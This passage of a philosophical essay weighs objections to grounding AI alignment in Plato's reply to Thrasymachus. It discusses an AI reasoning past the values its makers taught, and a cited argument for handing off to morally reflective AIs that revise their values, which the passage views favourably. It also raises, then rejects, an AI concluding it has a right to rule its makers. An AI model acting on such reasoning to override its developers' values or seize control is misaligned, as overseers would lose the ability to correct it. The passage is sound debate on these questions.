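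The same critic thinks that developers are trying to give AI good desires rather than rules it needs a reason to follow. An AI that cares about kindness and freedom might have no further reason to care about them, and might not need one. The philosopher answers that desires can conflict. Someone with one $100 bill may want both to give it to charity and to spend it on a good dinner, and then has to ask which desire they should act on.

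Another objection is practical. Developers can reward an AI for what it does, but they do not know how to teach it to value something *for a particular reason*. The philosopher agrees that no very good method exists yet, and suggests adding stories to the training data in which an AI faces a conflict between morality and self-interest and realises that morality is in its interest.

Another critic thinks a superintelligence that was good at philosophy would eventually work out what was really good for it, whatever its makers had taught it, and that nobody knows what it would conclude. This seems to be the most serious objection, because Plato's answer to Glaucon depends on what is actually good for the just man, and an AI might not keep a false belief about its own good. The philosopher had not considered this, but maintains that Thrasymachus would still need an answer.

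One could also ask who tied the AI's welfare to morality, and why. The philosopher answers that such an AI could see for itself that its values fit together, and would be glad to have them. But the same could be true of an AI that valued only paperclips. The philosopher allows that other sets of values may be equally stable, and concludes that developers should pick a good one instead of leaving the choice to the AI. That is sensible advice for developers, but it gives the AI no reason to think their choice was right.

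All of this assumes that philosophical arguments can change what an AI does. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* shares this assumption and argues that an AI that was good at philosophy could not be sure it ought to serve human wishes, because there might be an objective morality it ought to serve instead. On Dung's view, by contrast, an agent can know what it ought to do and not care. If so, Thrasymachus's argument is no great danger to an AI with good goals, because an AI that wanted people to be free would have no motive to stop wanting it just because it had learned where the wish came from.

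If arguments can change an AI's values, a bad argument might talk it out of good values, but the AI could also correct bad values when given a good argument. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, thinks this openness is worth having in a well-tested AI, and much better than locking in the values people hold now. Such an AI would have to consider the arguments of Callicles and Thrasymachus. Even if Thrasymachus persuaded it that its values mainly served its makers, it would need another argument to conclude that it had a right to rule them, and he does not offer one.
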